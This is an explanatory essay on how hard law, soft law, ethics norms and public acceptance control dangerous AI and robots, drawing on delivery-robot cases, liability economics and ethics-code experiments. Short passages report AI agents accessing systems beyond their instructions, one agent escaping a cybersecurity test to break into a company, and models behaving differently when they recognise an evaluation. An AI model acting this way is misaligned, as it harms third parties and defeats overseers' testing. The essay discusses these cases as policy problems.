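# Law, ethics and public acceptance as controls on dangerous AI and robots, and when to regulate

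## What law, ethics and public acceptance each control

Law, ethical norms and public acceptance are the main restraints on the companies, governments and individuals that build or use dangerous AI systems and robots. A court can order a robot maker to compensate a pedestrian, an engineer can refuse to release a product she believes is unsafe, and a neighbourhood can drive out a service its residents will not accept. These restraints differ in who enforces them, how soon they take effect and which wrongdoers they miss. Governments can also choose whether to write rules before a technology has hurt anyone or wait until it has.

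### The controls and their reach

Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and court judgments, which a state can enforce. Soft law consists of principles, codes, standards and pledges that no court enforces directly. Governments write a good deal of soft law themselves, and more than a dozen have issued guidelines for self-driving cars, according to the law professor Gary Marchant in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Marchant thinks soft law is the least bad option for AI because legislatures lag behind fast-moving technologies, which he calls the "pacing problem". In 2021 the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology, although Marchant recalls people insisting fifteen years earlier that only hard law could govern it.

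Soft law's weakness is enforcement. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 AI soft-law programmes and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. Where soft law does work, someone outside the courts usually controls something that the people or companies it covers want. For example, the top journals will not publish stem-cell research unless the scientists show that they followed agreed standards, and insurers can refuse to cover a company's legal liability. Once an industry has settled on a principle, a court may also hold a company liable for damage caused by ignoring it, so a soft rule can gain legal force without legislation. Marchant concedes that getting companies to comply is harder when compliance costs them money, as it would for a firm asked to give up profitable ways of manipulating its users.

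Ethical norms are beliefs about right conduct that a profession or community shares, whether or not they are written down. When a profession writes its norms down, the resulting code is soft law. A voluntary commitment is a specific public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. For example, according to TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will start in 5 UK cities*, Deliveroo promised when it announced its first British delivery robots that human riders would still carry "the majority of orders". Outsiders could in principle test a promise this specific, but they would need order data that Deliveroo holds.

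Social acceptance is the willingness of the public, buyers, workers and neighbours to tolerate a technology. People show whether they accept it through opinion (polls, petitions) and behaviour, which can include attacks. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* reported a second attack on a robot in the city centre within two weeks.

Three questions help show whether law, ethics or public acceptance can restrain someone who would rather ignore it: whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, poses these questions about legal rules, but they suit the other two controls equally well. It adds that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so a heavy fine does little if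 nobody expects to pay it.

| Control | Who sets the standard | Who notices a breach | What a breach costs | How fast the standard can change | Whom it fails to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard law | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Inspectors, police, whistleblowers, victims who sue | Fines, damages, a lost licence, prison | Weeks or months in a city; often years in a national legislature | Anonymous or foreign offenders; firms too poor to pay |
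| Soft law | Governments, standards bodies, industry groups | Auditors, insurers or journal editors, if anyone checks | Refused insurance or publication; sometimes later liability | Usually faster than a statute | Firms that lose money by complying and need nothing from the enforcer |
| Ethical norms | Professions and communities | Colleagues, and the wrongdoer's own conscience | Guilt, lost standing, staff who resign | Slowly, as opinion in the group shifts | People who do not share the norm, or who see only a fragment of the project |
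| Voluntary commitments | The company itself | Employees, journalists, campaigners | Bad publicity, lost trust | At once: the company can rewrite its promise | Every company that promised nothing |
| Social acceptance | The public, buyers, workers, neighbours | Whoever sees or suffers the effect | Lost sales, protest, vandalism, pressure for a ban | Within days of a vivid incident | Makers of systems the public never sees; military buyers |

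### Two different meanings of "before" and "after"

Ex ante regulation imposes duties that apply before any harm, such as testing, licensing or reporting. Ex post liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and a court usually decides it. The two overlap somewhat. Tort law (the law of civil wrongs, under which injured people sue) compensates victims afterwards, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the prospect of paying also makes companies more careful beforehand. Incident reporting also has features of both, because the duty applies before any harm but a company has nothing to report until something goes wrong. The institute classes incident reporting as a response to harm.

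The institute sees most value in prevention where nobody can reverse the harm, or where the harm arrives too fast for any remedy. However, prevention requires regulators to predict the harm, and they may forbid too much. Developers pay to comply with ex ante rules and typically pass the cost to customers, while under ex post liability the victim bears the loss first and then has to find a lawyer. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, summarise scholars who object that ex ante risk regulation treats adoption of a technology as inevitable and tends to miss harms that are hard to quantify.

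Regulation is proactive if lawmakers adopt it before the technology has caused the harm it addresses, and reactive if they adopt it because that harm has occurred. Licences and liability rules both exist in proactive and reactive forms, though people often assume that licences are always proactive and liability rules always reactive.

Minneapolis came close to proactively adopting an ex ante rule. On 1 October 2026 its council voted 7–6 to require a city licence for driverless taxis and a human monitor in each one, within reach of the steering and brakes. The taxi company Waymo was still mapping the streets then, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*. The rule's backers stressed the harm to drivers' livelihoods. One opponent complained that they had refused to wait for a full research report, the usual objection to acting early. The mayor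 vetoed the ordinance, and FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reported two weeks later that the council had failed to override him.

Coral Gables, Florida, adopted an ex ante duty, a speed limit for delivery robots, in response to its vice mayor's complaint that robots already on the city's pavements did not give way to disabled people (Infobae, *Coral Gables aprueba nuevas reglas para robots de delivery*, 2026).

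Liability rules can also come early or late. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and is still working out the insurance and liability details, with wider deployment of self-driving vehicles expected from 2027, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The government is therefore settling who pays before most of the accidents can happen. The American Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 came late. Card companies had been charging customers for fraud on lost and stolen cards, and Congress responded by limiting what a cardholder owed. Brookings' *AI needs more regulation, not less* presents this law as regulation that got ahead of a technology, but by its own account customers were already paying for fraud. Its other example fits better, since Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 as computerised credit bureaus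 were beginning to spread. The 1974 law does show that a liability rule can change what engineers build. Card networks could no longer pass on their losses, so they built one of the first commercial neural networks to detect fraud.

### What "dangerous" covers

The most familiar danger is injury by a machine, such as a robot arm crushing a worker's hand or a self-driving car hitting a cyclist. The harm is local, and the victim can usually identify the maker. Money can pay for treatment but cannot undo a death or a permanent disability. A new complication is that thousands of vehicles may run the same software, so a single fault can injure people in several cities before anyone corrects it.

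In cases of misuse, a person intends the harm and a capable model makes it easier. The Institute for Law & AI lists examples including fraudulent emails tailored to their targets at an unprecedented scale, and help for groups seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such harm can be widespread, and while a bank can refund a defrauded customer, the release of a pathogen can't be reversed. Rules against the capability itself also restrict defenders, because attackers and the people who repair software can use the same model to find flaws.

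An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) can also act outside its instructions, for example by entering a computer system its operator never told it to access. No person chose the harm, so laws that depend on a wrongdoer's intent are hard to apply, and a court would have to ask who was careless. The damage may stay on one machine or spread through a network, and although backups can restore deleted files, they can't make leaked files private again.

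Weapons that select their own targets cause irreversible harm. A single strike may be local, but a large deployment could kill people across a region. States are the most likely users, so consumer pressure and ordinary injury lawsuits can do little to control these weapons. Governments have discussed them in a United Nations group of experts.

### A delivery robot, from design to ban

A delivery robot is a wheeled box that carries groceries or a takeaway along the pavement at about walking speed. It belongs to the machine-injury category and is far from the most dangerous thing in this field, but it is a useful example because law, ethics and public acceptance have all already acted as controls on it.

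Control begins with design, when engineers decide how heavy a delivery robot is, what its sensors can detect and whether it gives way. In Arizona the law shapes those choices, because a company must have an agent who monitors the robot and can take physical control of it. British law does not define such a device. The rail minister, Hendy (2025), wrote that pavement robots probably count as mechanically propelled vehicles, and perhaps as motor vehicles, but that no court had tested the point. This leaves much to the designers' ethics. A decent norm would be that the robot yields to people who cannot easily step aside. Living Streets' *Delivery robots on UK pavements* (2026), a letter from a walking charity to the transport secretary, explains that a robot and a guide dog cannot pass each other on a narrow pavement, because the robot is designed to stay on the pavement and the dog is trained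 not to lead its owner into the road.

The next stage is the market, where the launch is the decisive moment because the operator generally sells deliveries and keeps the robot. In Sheffield the manufacturer Starship installed a hub at a scout hut without telling residents or council officers, according to the same letter; the council's electoral manager found it by accident while checking the building's access as a polling station. The council opened a planning investigation. At the national level, Lightwood (2026), in *Delivery Services*, told Parliament that ministers had approved no pavement-robot operations anywhere in the country. In July the Department for Transport's *Delivery Services* (2026) announced plans for official trials, with no permanent regulations before a public consultation.

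Living Streets, a campaigning charity, believes that Starship launches early on purpose because removing a technology from the streets is harder than keeping it out. The charity is guessing at the motive, but the difficulty is real. It is known as the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects.

Small breaches come before large ones, and bystanders spot most of them. A woman out running in Chicago filmed a cluster of robots blocking her route. The operator, Coco, blamed a deployment error and apologised, and ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports no other penalty.

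Courts become involved once someone is injured. On 22 September 2023, a Starship robot on the Arizona State University campus allegedly reversed without warning into Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant, and knocked her down. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) describes her claim, which rests on two grounds. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injury from a defective product even if it took care. Negligence requires proof of carelessness, and on this ground the suit also names an unidentified remote operator who, Perez alleges, either failed to stop the robot or steered it into her. Her lawyers also allege that the company broke the traffic rule on yielding to pedestrians. Rules set before an injury thus supply part of the standard for judging a claim afterwards, and injured residents of a city or state without rules for robots have less to support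 their claims.

No court has yet decided these allegations, and the report of the new lawsuit came nearly three years after the fall. Liability also depends on someone collecting evidence. When a robot hit a cyclist in Jersey City and broke his shoulder, a witness blocked the machine with her leg and photographed it before it carried on, according to News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026). Robot companies also face lawsuits over matters other than injury, such as the two class actions covered in CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026), which accuse the companies of illegally collecting biometric data.

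A ban need not wait for this litigation. *Automated Micro-Utility Devices* (Toronto Accessibility Advisory Committee, 2021) records a recommendation of 15 November 2021 to prohibit the robots on pavements and cycle tracks. Five weeks later, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots* (Carey, 2021) reported that the council had agreed to the ban, pending a provincial pilot scheme. Hard law can evidently move fast when a city council makes it and the nuisance is local.

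Elsewhere, public opposition has won limits short of a ban. In one Chicago ward, nearly 83% of the about 500 residents who answered a survey strongly opposed letting delivery robots expand. The alderman blocked the expansion but left Coco's existing service alone, so the headline of Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* overstates the result. In Glendale, California, a councillor complained in MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* that no one had asked permission to use the pavements. The council considered a moratorium but decided against it, according to Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. It later adopted a one-year pilot for two operators with 30 robots each, which the city can cancel on 30 days' notice, according to Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*.

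In each of these places, disapproval took effect through an official with legal power to act on it. In Florida, by contrast, state law gives delivery robots rights comparable to a pedestrian's and denies cities the power to ban them or cap their number. Coral Gables could only regulate how the robots behave. They may travel at no more than 11 km/h, must always yield, and may not stand for more than 30 minutes except during a pick-up or delivery. In Britain, Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports that the charity demanded an outright ban in the same month that Deliveroo's robots were due in London.

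Most of these steps stop working for a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its time). When a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, there is no bystander to film it, and the only record may be the developer's own. A general-purpose model also has too many uses for an engineer to list its likely accidents, as one could for a delivery robot. The person who misuses it may be anonymous or abroad, and the losses may exceed everything the developer owns, which would make the developer judgment-proof and weaken liability as a deterrent. A city council has little power over a service that its residents reach through the internet, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it run), nobody can recall the copies. Some legislatures have therefore imposed duties that do not depend on a witness. The Institute for Law & AI describes laws signed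 in California and New York in 2025 that require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents or face civil penalties. It also suggests regulating chips and cloud computing, because governments can reach a few suppliers there even when they cannot reach the eventual user, though restricting chips constrains medical research as much as weapons development.

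## Economic theory: safety rules before harm and liability after it

Economists judge liability mainly by how it changes behaviour before an accident. A company that expects to pay for every injury its robots cause has a reason to buy better sensors, up to the point where another dollar spent on them prevents less than a dollar of harm. A safety rule seeks the same result by requiring the sensors. The classic comparison is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* by the Harvard law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell (1983), published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984. Shavell argues that the choice between the two depends on four conditions: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

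### Strict liability and negligence

Strict liability and negligence, the two grounds of the Arizona delivery-robot suit, differ in whether an injurer that met the court's standard of care must still pay. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the basic model, in which a company spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), and the harm from an accident is h. The best x for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A strictly liable company bears that total, so it picks the best x out of self-interest. A company facing a negligence rule picks the same x, provided the court has set its standard there, because meeting the standard frees it from paying for harm and spending more would gain it nothing.

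Strict liability and negligence have different effects when courts know less than the model assumes. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm. To find negligence, it must also work out how much care was worth taking and how much the company took, and the standard leaves out any precaution the court cannot observe. For an AI developer, that could include how closely its staff read the results of safety tests. Negligence also doesn't limit how much of an activity a company does. A robotaxi company that drives carefully enough pays nothing for the crashes that still happen, so it puts more cars on the road than it would if it had to pay for those crashes. Strict liability tends to bring more claims, but each is cheaper to decide because nobody has to argue about fault.

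### Which way each condition points

Liability usually makes better use of information than safety rules do. A company tends to know better than any official what a precaution costs and how well it works, and strict liability lets the company weigh the two. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) supposes that a regulator knows the average danger in an industry but cannot tell one firm from another. The best it can do is require the care that suits the average firm, which is too much for the safe firms and too little for the dangerous ones. Regulation has the advantage if the regulator knows something the firms do not. Firms that underestimate a risk take too little care under liability, and a rule can correct them.

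Regulation works better than liability when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, since it has no financial reason to avoid losses beyond its assets. Regulation also works better when the company is unlikely to be sued. Victims may not know who hurt them, or even that they were exposed to anything, as with an odourless carcinogen. If the harm is spread thinly over many people, each person's loss may be too small to justify suing.

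Liability is generally cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors have to check firms that may never hurt anyone. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) builds on this difference. The saving is largest when accidents are rare. It disappears when an inspector can check compliance at a glance, or when a harm affects millions of people and each would have to prove a separate loss.

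Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this pattern, leaving everyday accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly. His argument is theoretical, however, and how it applies to AI and robots depends on facts about each technology.

Accidents with industrial robots are much like everyday accidents. The manufacturer and the factory know the machine's speed, its reach and where people stand. An accident typically injures one worker, who knows which machine caused the injury and whose losses an established manufacturer or its insurer can pay. These facts all favor liability, but a rule requiring a fence or an emergency stop is still worth having because an inspector can check compliance in minutes.

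The conditions are more mixed for self-driving cars. The company holds the driving data, and victims of a crash can usually identify the vehicle. Most companies could pay for a single crash, but a faulty update sent to a whole fleet might produce more claims than a small company could pay. Litigation is also expensive. About half of all American tort litigation concerns car accidents, and Shavell suspects that much of it may be wasted, since drivers already take care for fear of injury or prosecution. That reasoning does not apply well to driverless cars, because software has no fear of injury and the engineers who wrote it are not in the car. The prospect of paying damages therefore matters more as a reason to take care.

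For frontier models, the choice between liability and regulation depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives one customer bad advice about a tax return, the customer knows who supplied it and the developer can pay. If the model helps an attacker disable a power grid, the developer may be unable to pay for the damage, and the victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Supervision is relatively cheap because only a few companies build frontier models, while lawsuits from everyone who lost power would be very costly. Three of the four conditions therefore favour regulation for catastrophic harms. The exception is knowledge, because the developer understands its own model better than an official does. Regulators therefore have a reason to start with duties to test and report, which give them information, before they prescribe particular safeguards.

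### The judgment-proof problem in numbers

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. Expected harm would fall from $100 million a year to $10 million. Society would gain $90 million a year for $50 million, so the precaution is worth taking.

A firm with 1 billion in assets, however, can lose at most 1 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected loss from 10 million to 1 million. The firm skips the precaution because it would spend 50 million to save 9 million. The table gives the expected yearly cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, first for society and then for this firm under different legal arrangements. These figures hold if victims always sue and insurers charge exactly the expected loss.

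| Who bears the cost, and under what arrangement | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Cheaper choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Society as a whole | 100 | 60 | Take it |
| The firm, strict liability | 10 | 51 | Skip it |
| The firm, negligence | 10 | 50 | Skip it |
| The firm, precaution required by law | Illegal | 51 | Take it |
| The firm, compulsory full insurance priced on its precautions | 100 | 60 | Take it |
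| The firm, compulsory full insurance at a flat price | 100 | 150 | Skip it |
| The firm, punitive damages for near misses | 100 | 60 | Take it |

Under strict liability, a firm saves money by taking the precaution only if it has at least about 5.6 billion to lose. Under negligence the threshold falls to 5 billion, because a firm that takes the precaution escapes liability altogether. Even a firm that could pay the full 10 billion would skip the precaution if it thought the chance of a successful suit was below about 56%. Splitting liability also weakens the incentive. If a model's developer and the company deploying it were each strictly liable for half the harm, a precaution that only the developer could take would save the developer 45 million and cost it 50 million. Shavell's survey finds negligence superior when several injurers act independently, since a careless company is then liable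 for all the harm if the others were careful.

*A mandated precaution* works because the firm can afford the precaution even though it could never pay for the catastrophe. The penalty for disobedience can also be modest. Skipping the precaution gains this firm 41 million a year, so a fine of just over 82 million would deter it even if inspectors caught only half of all violations. But the regulator must choose the right precaution. If the measure actually cut the chance of disaster only to 0.6%, the law would force firms to spend 50 million to prevent 40 million of expected harm.

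*Compulsory insurance* turns the risk of a remote disaster into a yearly cost. The firm would never buy full cover voluntarily, because 90 million of the 100 million premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If the law requires full cover, an insurer that can observe the precaution will cut the premium to 10 million for a firm that takes it. If the insurer cannot observe it, the premium stays the same and the firm loses even the 9 million incentive it had without insurance. If the law required only 2 billion of cover, the firm and its insurer would have at most 3 billion at stake, and the precaution would save them only 27 million.

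The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes *punitive damages for near misses*. Courts would award these damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe too large to insure or compensate. Suppose these smaller accidents are ten times as likely as the catastrophe, with a yearly risk of 10% without the precaution and 1% with it. The firm's assets fall 9 billion short of the full harm from a catastrophe, so the 1% yearly risk of catastrophe without the precaution leaves 90 million a year of expected harm uncompensated. Charging the firm 900 million for each near miss, on top of damages for the small accident itself, restores the missing incentive to take the precaution, and the firm can just afford it.

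That result depends heavily on how common near misses are. If they were only twice as likely as the catastrophe, the charge would have to be 4.5 billion, which the firm could not pay. The precaution must also prevent both kinds of accident, and a court must estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. If an event injures nobody, there may be no one who can sue.

Shavell's survey describes other remedies. A tax equal to expected harm would work like the well-priced insurance premium, except that the state would have to estimate the risk. Courts can also hold a richer party liable if it has some control over the injurer. A lender that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason not to fund a reckless borrower, and the same liability could be applied to an investor in a small AI developer. The threat of prison can deter a manager who has no more money to lose.

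### Why the two tools can work together

Economists long treated liability and regulation as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to run. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) challenged this in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* by looking at firms that do not know how much care a court will demand. Such a firm may take too much or too little care, even if it can pay every judgment.

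Suppose a firm that could pay the full 10 billion is deciding whether to take the same 50 million precaution. Its lawyers think there is a 40% chance that a court would call skipping it negligent, so skipping it costs an expected 40 million, less than the precaution. Suppose a regulator then requires some cheaper minimum measures, and the firm had originally put a one-third probability on courts accepting even less than that minimum. If the firm now rules those outcomes out, its estimated chance of being found negligent rises from 40% to 60%. Skipping the full precaution now costs an expected 60 million, so the firm takes it. The minimum rule has produced more care than it required because it changed what the firm expects from the courts.

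This is why the best safety standard, when used alongside negligence, is generally lower than the best standard used alone. The working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), also shows when combining the two does harm. If firms know the legal standard fairly precisely, a little extra care sharply reduces their chance of being found negligent, so they tend to take more care than is worthwhile, and a minimum rule adds to the excess. The paper uses car accidents as its example of low uncertainty and genetic engineering, then a new technology, as its example of high uncertainty. Frontier AI is more like genetic engineering. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needed one further assumption, which they describe as mild.

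Kolstad and his co-authors left bankruptcy out of their model. Shavell's companion model includes it, and there combining regulation with liability helps only under some conditions. A moderate safety standard can deal with the safer firms while the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous ones to do more. But if firms can pay only a small part of the harm they cause, or victims hardly ever sue, liability adds nothing to a well-chosen standard, and the regulator should not relax that standard. Lawsuits can therefore supplement a moderate standard for a self-driving car company with solid finances, but not for a developer whose model could cause damage worth a hundred times its assets, at least for that harm. This makes a light rule "backed by liability" a sensible policy for ordinary accidents but a poor one for catastrophes.

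### Can courts handle AI?

The strongest recent argument for liability is that nobody can list AI's harms in advance. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that some harms appear only when people use a system in the real world, so even sophisticated risk assessments will miss them. Tran thinks research on responsible AI has concentrated on prevention and neglected the question of who should pay when prevention fails. Lawmakers can write a liability rule without naming the harm beforehand. A statute requiring tests for biased hiring would not help someone defamed by a chatbot, but a general duty to pay for injuries might.

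Unpredictability strengthens the case for liability as compensation more than as deterrence. Liability makes a company careful only if the company has some idea of what harms it might have to pay for. If developers cannot foresee a harm any better than regulators can, they will not know which precautions to take, even under the threat of a lawsuit. The threat may still give them a reason to investigate, which would be a benefit under strict liability, where not knowing about a risk is no defense. Shavell lists the effect of liability on the investigation of risks among the questions that still need research.

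Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, is more confident about courts. People choose what a machine-learning system optimises, select its training data, decide where to deploy it and judge whether to intervene once it is running. He argues that courts can trace these choices to identifiable companies and divide liability among them without asking whether the machine had intentions of its own. This answers the claim that no human is responsible for AI harm. However, Hilbert would grade responsibility by how specific a person's intent was and how foreseeable the result was. People would then bear the least responsibility for unforeseen harms, which are the harms that make liability attractive to Tran. Strict liability avoids this problem but makes developers pay for accidents they had no practical way to prevent.

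Proof is a more immediate obstacle. Tran describes a victim who must show a defect or carelessness inside an opaque system, using evidence that the defendant holds. Responsibility can also be split along the supply chain. If a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is the obvious defendant, but the law on the American developer's share of liability is unsettled. Hilbert concedes much of this and lists shared responsibility and proof of fault inside opaque models among the gaps in existing law. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, discussed later, recognises the claimant's disadvantage.

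Good records can help a court reconstruct much of what happened. Hilbert cites an AI agent that escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into an unrelated company over four and a half days, leaving a recoverable record of roughly 17,600 actions. A legal duty to keep such logs would have to be in place before the harm, so this is another case in which regulation makes liability more effective.

Courts are also slow. The delivery-robot suit in Arizona was still undecided three years after the alleged injury, and a developer may replace a model several times in that time. Delay weakens deterrence less if companies are sure they will eventually pay, but it leaves victims without money and other developers without guidance. It is worst when the same fault keeps causing harm while the case is pending.

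Some losses, such as a death, cannot be made good. Shavell notes that courts often base damages for a death on the victim's lost future earnings, so the payments for children and elderly people are low and deter too little. He suggests adding a fine, paid to the state, which would raise the cost to the injurer without treating money as a replacement for the person. In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach conclude that where death or serious injury leaves victims only partly compensated, negligence liability alone is inefficient and the best policy may combine it with safety rules. A right to sue afterwards is worthless if a catastrophe destroys the defendant, the courts or most of the potential claimants.

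Checking systems beforehand also has a weakness. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, reviews a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents in high-risk government work should need a certificate showing that they obey the law. They doubt that liability is enough where violations are hard to detect and officials have immunity. Hernandez Delgado replies that an agent may behave lawfully during a test and differently once supervision loosens, and cites experiments in which capable models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation. If so, a certificate would be a poor substitute for monitoring after release. This objection weakens the case for one-off approval, but it does not make lawsuits better at preventing irreversible harm.

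### When insurers would reduce risk

Insurance could in principle supply some of the missing supervision. An insurer that might have to pay a $10 billion claim has a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards, charge more for weak ones and refuse the worst applicants. It can also require the developer to pay the first part of any loss, or it can fund safety research itself. But insurance creates moral hazard, where the insured company takes less care because someone else will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect.

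Trout argues that an insurer's effect on safety depends first on how badly companies would behave without insurance. An insurer adds little when customers can see a danger and refuse to buy, because they already discipline the seller. It can do more when the potential victims are strangers and the losses are catastrophic, because market pressure against carelessness is weak and executives may dismiss a disaster they have never seen. Trout finds several such problems in frontier AI, where developers are racing for market share, founders tend to be overconfident, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its competitors.

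It is less certain that insurers would correct these problems. Critics have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout therefore wants a narrow mandate covering catastrophic harms, which ordinary policies typically exclude, and a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Without rivals, the insurer would have less reason to offer cheap cover on easy terms. Each developer would also have a stake in the others' safety. The mandate would bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because they leave the risk with that company.

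Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research. His proposal would also need an insurer with enough money to pay. If a 10 billion dollar claim would bankrupt the insurer, the judgment-proof problem has moved from the developer to its insurer, and the premium will understate the danger. For nuclear accidents, Tran notes, governments have sometimes had to cover losses above a ceiling for private insurers. A similar guarantee for AI would protect victims, but it would weaken the insurer's reason to be strict unless the state charged for the risk.

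The remaining difficulty is pricing the insurance. Car insurers learn from large numbers of crashes, but an insurer of catastrophic AI harm would have few or no claims from which to estimate a 1% risk or distinguish it from a 0.1% risk. It would have to rely on tests, incident reports and access to the developer's systems. If developers can refuse that access, the insurer can only charge them all roughly the same premium. In the worked example, a flat premium left the firm with no reason to buy the precaution.

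## Experiments: whether ethics codes and safety rules change what people choose

The economic case for liability and regulation assumes that companies respond to costs. Ethics codes are meant to influence the people inside those companies, most of whom will never pay a fine or a judgment themselves. Researchers can test a code by giving it to randomly chosen participants and comparing their choices with those of the other participants. They can test the public's reaction to a proposed rule in a similar way, by changing one detail and asking whether people would still buy the product.

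### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics, adopted in 1972, to be a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then judged 11 briefly described dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure". Seven of the dilemmas came from problems programmers had posted on an online forum.

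The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any vignette. The result for students was the same when the researchers counted only those who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

On some vignettes, nearly everyone chose the ethical option even without the code, which left little room for improvement. In one, 27 of the 29 students with the ACM code chose to stay late at work rather than download data to a personal hard drive and carry on at home, as did 32 of the 34 without it. On another vignette, the code apparently didn't help even though there was much more room for improvement. This vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have written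 such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

The experiment's null result is weaker than it first looks. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the study compares a specific code with a general statement of good intentions and cannot show what happens when a company says nothing about ethics. The groups were also small, so the experiment makes a large effect unlikely but could easily have missed a modest one. A standard power calculation suggests that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the professional groups only if it was at least about 27 percentage points, or about 35 for the students. On the vignette about collecting user data, 28% of the students with the code and 44% of those without it chose the first option, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

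Evidence from other fields is mixed. McNamara and his co-authors cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite Harrington, who found that codes did little to stop employees from misusing computers and that an employee's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

The content of the ACM code may be part of the explanation. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the revised code offers aspirational guidance, and its drafters replaced "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles" to make this clear. They wanted professionals to weigh the principles in varied situations, not follow them unthinkingly. Such a code gives a developer deciding how much user data to collect some considerations but no answer, so two people can read it carefully and still choose differently.

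Knowledge of a real scandal seemed to matter more than the ethics code. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case when the researchers asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, and none of them would have written the cheating software. Students who did not mention the case were significantly more willing to write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers to connect their own decisions with notorious cases. However, the study did not randomly assign this knowledge. Students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics, or they may have known which answer would look bad. Showing the story to a random half of the participants would test whether knowing about it changes their choices.

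### Moral reminders and oaths

A famous experiment, published by Mazar, Amir and Ariely in 2008, had suggested that reminding people of morality could stop them cheating. It tested their theory that people cheat for gain, but only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest. If the theory is right, people should cheat less just after being reminded of honesty.

The 229 participants first wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. They then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to exactly 10. Half of them tore out the worksheet and reported their own score, so they could lie without anyone finding out. In this group, those who had recalled books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. Participants who handed in their worksheets solved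 about 3.1, whichever list they had written. The reminder appeared to have eliminated cheating. Other researchers cited the article more than 1,600 times in the following decade, and it supported a set of policy recommendations made to President Obama.

A much larger test did not reproduce the result. In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a protocol they had published in advance and the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 students in 19 of the laboratories. Among students who could cheat, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed on average 0.11 *more* grids than those who had recalled books, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The original reduction of 1.45 is far outside that range. The reminder was also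 no more effective in laboratories with more religious participants.

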